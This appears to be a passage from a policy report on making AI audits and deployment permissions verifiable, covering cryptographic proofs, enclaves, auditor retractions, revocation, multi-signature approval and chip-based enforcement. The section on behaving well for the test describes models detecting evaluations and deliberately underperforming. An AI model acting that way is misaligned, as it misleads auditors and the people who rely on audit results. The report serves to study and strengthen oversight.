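The difficulty is producing the proofs. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, one proof took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and needed a 219-gigabyte key. Checking the proof took less than three seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token, so proving the answers to a 500-question exam with one-letter answers would take about 16 days on one machine, though several machines could share the work. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 7,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in these tests, an image generator with about 1.1 million.

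*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, which also covers training. The developer publishes commitments to the training data and the final weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask for any calculation on the hidden data or weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. Checking whether a film recommendation system was suppressing an item cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision. Comparing 1,020 training images with a copyright holder's work cost $108. The most expensive audit, which involved training the recommendation system twice, cost $8,456.

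These prices are for small recommendation systems and image classifiers. ZkAudit also doesn't protect against poisoned training data, which somebody has manipulated to make the model misbehave. The proof would correctly show that the model was trained on the poisoned data.

| System | Hardware makers to trust | Largest model tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Amazon | 8 billion parameters, 4-bit | About 48 times the GPU price per token |
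| Laminator | Intel | 14.7 million parameters | Up to 0.35% more time for an accuracy test |
| PAL\*M | Intel and Nvidia | 8 billion parameters | 0.9% to 11.2% of the total time for MMLU |
| zkSNARK evaluation | None | 1.1 million parameters | 46 minutes per token for a tiny language model |
| ZkAudit | None | Small image classifiers and recommendation systems | $0.42 to $8,456 per audit |

The percentages for Laminator and PAL\*M exclude the overhead of running in an enclave, so they aren't directly comparable with the figure for Attestable Audits.

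Zero-knowledge methods have improved since 2024, and researchers have applied them to larger language models. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such proofs as computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends them for occasional audits where nobody wants to rely on hardware, and enclaves where people accept that reliance. Of the two, only an enclave is realistic for the developer's model, provided the model fits inside one.

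### The right test, used hard enough

Even if the hardware has attested everything in the table of four parts that a machine can attest, the hospital still needs to know whether the test was suitable. South and colleagues write that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, a model can do well on 500 general messages and still give dangerous advice about drug doses.

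Suitability is harder to judge when the questions are secret, because the hospital has only a hash and the auditor's description. A medical association could read the questions in confidence and sign a statement about them, as in the Laminator example. The association would then be another issuer whose interests the hospital has to consider.

A suitable test can give a correct score and still be too weak to show what a persistent user can achieve. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, and each new wording gives it another independent chance to fail. A test that uses one wording per request will find about 1% harmful answers. A user who tries 100 wordings will get at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

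Auditors therefore also use people who adapt each message to the model's last answer. An enclave could record and sign the whole conversation, but that wouldn't show that a more skilful team would have failed too. The claim should at least state how many people took part, how long they worked, and what access they had, such as whether they had to get past the developer's safety filters or could fine-tune the model.

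### Behaving well for the test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Schnabl and colleagues mention research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Underperforming would make a model look safer in a test for dangerous skills, such as helping with a cyberattack.

An enclave hides the questions from the developer, but the model still receives them. In the prototype, the MMLU prompt told the model to answer with a single letter, which a nurse using the model would rarely ask for. If a model behaved well only in response to such prompts, the hardware would sign an accurate record of the test, but that record wouldn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

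The auditor could disguise the test by placing its questions among ordinary hospital messages, and compare the results with those from an obvious test. If the model does much worse on the disguised version, the auditor has found a problem. If the results are similar, the model may be consistent, or it may have recognised both tests. The auditor has to judge which is more likely.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

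Attestable Audits runs the model in an enclave while the hospital uses it, to stop the developer from serving a cheaper model than the audited one. The enclave fetches the audit attestation from the log, hashes the model it has received, and shuts down if that hash doesn't match the one in the attestation. It then returns each answer with an attestation that links the model, the message, the answer and the audit score.

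The added time depends on how often the hospital wants an attestation. With PAL\*M, answering a single question with Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mainly because the system had to hash the whole model. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227.

South and colleagues suggest challenges as a method that takes less computation. The hospital keeps the answers it receives and occasionally asks the developer to prove that the audited weights produced one of them. If another model produced 5% of the answers and the hospital challenges 50 at random, the chance that it challenges at least one of that model's answers is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The developer could still pass a challenge if both models give the same answer, which is likely for easy questions. The check also has to tolerate small differences from rounding and randomness.

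*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for governing models in use and finds that 15 already have commercial technology behind them. However, it concludes that these are ready only if the company running the model cooperates, and its list of threats includes a company that lies about which model it runs. The hospital could refuse any answer without a valid attestation, but it would need a contract requiring the developer to provide attestations.

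### When two auditors disagree

Suppose a second auditor tests the model and reports a failure. The credential should carry both claims in full, each with its own signature, and the registry shouldn't combine them into an overall verdict. If every claim lists the four parts separately, the hospital can see where the auditors differ.

| Where the claims first differ | Likely explanation | What the hospital can do |
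|---|---|---|
| Model | The auditors tested different versions | Find out which version is on sale |
| Test | One test was harder or had a different purpose | Give more weight to the test closer to its own use |
| Score | Randomness, or a mistake by one auditor | Ask for repeated runs in an enclave |
| Conclusion | The auditors set different limits | Read their reasons and choose a limit |

Randomness alone can change whether a model passes an audit. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the same 4-bit model using three machine configurations, and measured 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% toxic answers. They attribute such small differences to random choices in generating text. If the limit were 2%, the model would fail once and pass twice. Auditors should therefore report how many times they ran the test and the range of scores, or set the limit far enough from the result that chance is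 unlikely to change the outcome.

The developer must not be able to hide either claim. If the hospital accepted the model after any one pass, the developer could keep hiring auditors until one passed it. But a careless or hostile auditor could block the model if any one failure were enough to reject it. The hospital could instead require a signed reply to every failure. The reply would include the failed audit's hash to link the two, and might explain that the second auditor tested an older version.

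### Who chose the auditor?

None of these proofs shows who appointed the auditor or paid for its work. The Gujarat experiment suggests that both can affect what an auditor reports. Each audit claim should therefore name the parties that appointed, paid and accredited the auditor. The auditor could lie about any of these, so each of those parties should confirm its own role. For example, if the registry drew the auditor's name at random, it can sign a record of the draw because it knows first-hand that the draw took place.

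An accreditation is a claim about the auditor, so it has to name the auditor's public key rather than the model's hash. The hospital can then match that key with the key on the audit claim. The accreditation should also state what kind of audit it covers, since an auditor accredited for financial accounts may know little about testing AI models. If the accrediting body withdrew the accreditation in May, the auditor would still have been accredited when it tested the model in March. But the hospital should find out why it was withdrawn, because the reason may involve the auditor's work in March.

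## Can permission to deploy be attested this way?

A compute figure or a test score is a record of something that has already happened, and it is either right or wrong. But the regulator makes the statement "the developer may deploy this model" true by signing it, provided that the regulator has the power to do so and has followed the required procedure. The hospital therefore has to check whether the signer had the authority, what the permission covers, and whether it still holds.

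The law may treat the signed credential as the permission itself, or as a copy of a decision that the regulator has recorded elsewhere. Somebody who steals the regulator's key can forge credentials. If a credential is only a copy, a forged one creates no permission, and the hospital can detect it by checking the official register. If the credential is the permission itself, there may be no register to check.

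### Did the signer have the power?

A list that ties a key to the regulator shows only who signed a statement. Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, treat the statement's legal effect as a separate question. If the regulator signed a permission it had no legal power to grant, the signature would pass verification, but the permission could still be void.

The head of the regulator is also unlikely to sign every permission personally. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) propose that each delegation to an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, must narrow the set of permitted actions. The same rule suits officials. Suppose the regulator allows its regional office to approve models for scheduling and letter-writing until December. If the office signs a permission for letter-writing and diagnosis until the following March,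 the hospital should not rely on the part about diagnosis, or on any of it after December. Software could check these limits if every delegation were a signed claim, but Otsuka and colleagues report that no deployed standard covers chains of several delegations.

### What the permission has to contain

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a signed certificate that hospitals, insurers and regulators could check by computer. It would authorise a deployment instead of a model, because whether a model is lawful depends on where and for what purpose somebody uses it. The certificate contains the deployment's identifier and scope, the version of the rules applied, the decision with any conditions, a hash of the evidence, an expiry date and the revocation status. A status written into a signed certificate can't change, so the hospital needs a pointer to the current one. For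 the running example, the permission might contain the following:

| Part | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hashes of the weights, safety filters and standing instructions | The developer deploys an untested version |
| Uses | Drafting discharge letters | The hospital uses the model for diagnosis |
| Places | Hospitals in the regulator's country | A hospital abroad relies on a permission that has no force there |
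| Conditions | A doctor approves every letter | The model sends letters unsupervised |
| Evidence | Hashes of the audit result and the compute claims | Nobody connects the permission to an audit that the auditor later retracts |
| Dates | Valid from 1 June for one year | An old permission remains in use indefinitely |
| Status | The address of a status service and the key that signs its answers | The hospital can't find out about a withdrawal |

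Saparning calls for conditions that machines can verify. This works for dates and places, but a log can show only that a doctor clicked "approve", not that the doctor read the letter.

His rule for granting permission also needs correcting. The rule scores a deployment on risk, alignment, harm to third parties, control and auditability, and permits the deployment if every score reaches a threshold. But he defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would pass that test more easily unless regulators reversed the scale. He also expects hashes to expose fake audits, but they would expose only changes made after an audit was filed.

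### The auditor retracts its result

Suppose the regulator granted the permission in June and the hospital has used the model for letters since July. In September, the following happens:

1. **Monday.** The auditor discovers that the AI model that judged the test answers had missed nine harmful ones. The correct score is 21 harmful answers out of 500, or 4.2%, which is above the limit of 3%.
2. **Tuesday.** The auditor signs a retraction that contains the hash of the original claim, the reason and the date. The registry logs it and notifies every issuer whose claims refer to that hash, which requires no judgement about the audit.
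3. **Wednesday.** The regulator suspends the permission from noon.
4. **Friday.** The hospital's software downloads the new status and stops using the model.

Every signature in the original credential still verifies on Friday, so a reader who checks only signatures would see a passed audit and a permission with nine months left.

The hospital may later have to show whether its use on Thursday was lawful. Li and Xia point out that the status on the day of an inspection can't replace the status at the time of the event. They also say that a revocation doesn't by itself determine whether earlier actions were valid, so the rules have to specify this, including what happens when news of a withdrawal arrives late. The audit result was wrong from the day the auditor signed it, but the law or the regulator determines when the permission ends, and the regulator could give existing customers until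 Friday to stop.

### Should the permission lapse with the audit?

The simplest rule would end a permission automatically when any claim it rests on ends. This would keep the model from staying on sale on the basis of an audit that the auditor no longer supports. But it would also let the auditor end a permission that only the regulator can grant, and anyone who stole the auditor's key could disable a tool used in every hospital. This is the same problem as the veto by a conflicted issuer, but here it would affect patients.

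Automatic lapse could also discourage auditors from admitting mistakes, because a correction would stop their client's sales the same day. And many corrections would not change the decision. If a permission rests on four claims, and each independently has a 3% chance per year of a retraction that turns out not to matter, the chance of a needless interruption in a given year is 1 − 0.97^4, or about 11%.

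Letting the permission continue until the regulator acts would keep the regulator in control, but a slow regulator could leave an unsafe model in use for months. A deadline is a reasonable compromise. Under the permission's terms, a retracted audit could block new customers immediately and end existing use after 14 days unless the regulator confirms the permission. The regulator can choose a different consequence for each claim. A correction of the compute total from 6 × 10^25 to 6.1 × 10^25 operations might need only a note, while evidence that the wrong model was tested could justify stopping deployment immediately.

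### How quickly does a withdrawal reach the hospital?

The regulator can communicate a withdrawal in three common ways. It can issue short-lived permissions and stop renewing them, publish a list of withdrawn permissions, or answer a query each time somebody checks a permission's status. The epoch keys described earlier use the first method. Petrie and colleagues also suggest it for chips, with time-limited operating licences that an authority can in effect revoke by refusing to renew them.

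| Method | Longest delay | If the regulator's server fails | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission renewed every week | 7 days | The model keeps its permission until the current week ends | Nothing about the hospital, because the developer fetches the renewal |
| List of withdrawals, downloaded daily | 1 day | The hospital uses yesterday's list | That the hospital downloads the list |
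| Status query before every use | Seconds | The hospital must stop or continue without an answer | When and how often the hospital uses the model |

The third method is the fastest, but it depends most on the server. Even a service that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. If the hospital continues whenever it gets no answer, a developer that has lost its permission can benefit from blocking the queries. If the hospital stops instead, a failure at the regulator interrupts work in every hospital. Li and Xia want the parties to agree beforehand on what happens during an outage. One option they give is to continue for a limited time, record which check is missing and how old the last answer was, and check again later.

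The developer could instead fetch a signed status every hour and attach it to the model's answers. The hospital would then learn of a withdrawal within an hour, and the regulator would see only the developer's requests. The developer can't fake a fresh status, although it can keep showing the last good one until it expires. For the hospital, an hourly status and a one-year permission would be sensible. The permission's expiry date would make the regulator review its decision even if nobody reported a problem.

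### Withdrawal by letter in June 2026

A US government order in June 2026 used none of these methods. It covered two models from the AI company Anthropic: Claude Fable 5, which was publicly available, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The Russian technology site The Geek, in *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

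Credentials might have allowed a narrower cut-off by letting users prove their nationality without revealing anything else. All users would have needed suitable credentials, and Anthropic would have had to be ready to check them. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, notes that people also reach such models indirectly, through company tools and autonomous agents. An agent would need a credential tied to the person it was working for. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If ten employees' agents share one key, the model's host can't tell which of those employees are foreign nationals.

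The trigger for the export controls resembled the auditor's retraction. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. The letter ended the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). These are product names, so it is unclear from the quoted words whether a later model called Fable would be covered.

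Anthropic also complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. Li and Xia's design allows for such a dispute. The challenger signs a record that identifies the contested claim and states the grounds, the counter-evidence, the remedy sought and a deadline for a reply. The challenge stays next to the original claim, and if the parties can't agree, an adjudicator named in advance decides. The design is conceptual, with no prototype. In the running example, the developer could use it to contest the auditor's retraction, and the hospital would see both sides while it waited for the outcome.

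### Which regulators can restrict a model?

Greenberg Traurig calls the June directive the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In July, two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was deciding who could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a nominally voluntary review before release. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the arrangement de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. The framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered.

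Proposals in Congress would create formal powers to suspend dangerous systems, but they have not become law (Tam, *United States*). A rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips and for large data centres that serve companies based in China and certain other countries, but not for releasing a model (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). New York will require large developers to register by 1 January 2027 and can fine them up to $3 million for repeated violations (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*), but registering a company does not mean approving each of its models. In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

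No regulator appears to issue these decisions as signed permits that a customer's software can check. Saparning says the AI Act produces no machine-readable statement that a given system may perform a given clinical function in a given hospital.

### Permission that needs several signatures

A permission attested by only one department depends on that department's politics and the security of its key. Threshold issuance would require several agencies to take part, but it can hide which ones did. Separate signatures are better for a public decision because each agency has to answer for its own.

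Some researchers want to apply this to training, so that a large run can't start without approval from several parties. Ansari describes several versions, which differ in who must sign. In one, every required party has to approve the run. In another, by Petrie and colleagues, the signers are governments, and the rule could demand all of them or a majority. Ansari compares the idea to the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons. He rates it "speculative" and says that no prototype exists. In outline, it could work as follows:

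1. The developer describes the run, with hashes of the code and the starting weights, a list of chips and a maximum number of operations. The finished model doesn't exist yet, so the approval can't contain its hash.
2. Each signatory reviews the description and signs it.
3. The chips check the signatures against stored public keys and a stored rule, such as "three of five".
4. The chips stop when they reach the approved number of operations, and the developer has to ask again.

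Choosing a rule involves a trade-off. The last column below assumes five signatories, each with an independent 5% chance of not replying in time.

| Rule | Stolen keys needed to approve a secret run | Refusals needed to block a run | Chance that silence alone blocks a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 1 | 5 | Almost zero |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 0.1% |
| All five | 5 | 1 | 22.6% |

Ansari lists key management among the open problems. In one chip design he describes, the manufacturer builds the authority's public key permanently into the chip, so nobody can replace it with software. If a thief copies the matching secret key, or a government leaves the agreement, the chips will keep accepting signatures made with the old key. A way to change keys would solve this, but an attacker could then try to install their own. Li and Xia advise distributing replacements for the most important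 keys through a separately governed channel, because a compromised key can't be trusted to authorise its successor.

An unresponsive signatory is also difficult to handle. If silence counts as refusal, a government can block a rival's project by doing nothing, but if it counts as consent, anyone who can delay the request can get the signatory's approval that way. The rules could name a deputy who signs after a deadline, although the deputy might have different interests. It would also make sense to require fewer signatures to stop a run than to start one. For example, any one signatory could pause a run for three days, but extending the pause would require three signatories.

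The most political problem is who chooses the signatories. If the developer's government picks all five, requiring three signatures adds little independence. If rival states are signatories, they learn about planned runs and may withhold their signatures for commercial reasons. The group also needs a rule for admitting and removing members, and whoever controls that rule can eventually control the approvals.

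### Who can stop the model?

A withdrawn permission has an effect only if somebody acts on it.

| Who enforces | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting provider | Suspend the account or shut down the model | The developer can move to another host or use its own machines |
| Chip | Refuse to run without a current licence | Governance-grade versions still need research, and existing chips lack the feature |
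| Customer | Refuse to use a model without a valid permission | This protects only that customer |
| Regulator | Order a withdrawal and impose fines | This takes time, and the regulator's power may end at the border |

The hosting provider is the most practical choice at present for enforcing a withdrawal of permission. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that the major commercial providers already control access for each customer, and that some can suspend a running deployment. But if the developer hosts its own model, it has to enforce the withdrawal against itself. None of the 20 mechanisms he rates is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model.

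Chips could enforce a decision without the host's cooperation. One design in Ansari's hardware study puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, and each block disables part of the chip when its licence expires. The blocks add about 400 million transistors (40,000 each), which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. In a milder version, a chip without a licence still runs at 1% of its normal speed. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because many states won't accept chips that another government can switch off.

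When a model loses permission, the hospital also has to make sure its letter-writing software stops sending requests to it. After the June directive, Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every tool that could call the suspended models, including tools that refer to them by another name or switch models automatically. The firm also recommended recording when access ended and which model replaced the suspended one. The replacement would need its own permission.

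### After somebody copies the weights

All these methods assume that whoever runs the model checks the permission's status or uses a host or chip that does. Someone who runs a copy of the weights on ordinary computers can ignore the withdrawal. The copy has the same hash as the original, so a reader who checks only the hash would find a genuine permission for it.

Terms attached to a model also get lost quickly. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from AI models to the applications built on them. Licences written specifically for machine learning, which can prohibit uses such as surveillance, carried over to the application in only 4.2% of cases. The study recommends combining them with contracts or controlled access. Developers issue these licences, whereas a regulator would issue a permit, but a permit attached to a downloadable file could be lost just as easily.

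Hardware can help if it protects the weights before anyone copies them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training so that only authorised chips can run them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the guarantee processors discussed earlier could prevent weights from moving to unapproved devices. But model locking doesn't stop the developer from misusing the model on its own authorised chips, and neither method can recall weights that are already public. The hospital could still refuse to use a copy without a current permission, but it couldn't stop anyone else from running one.
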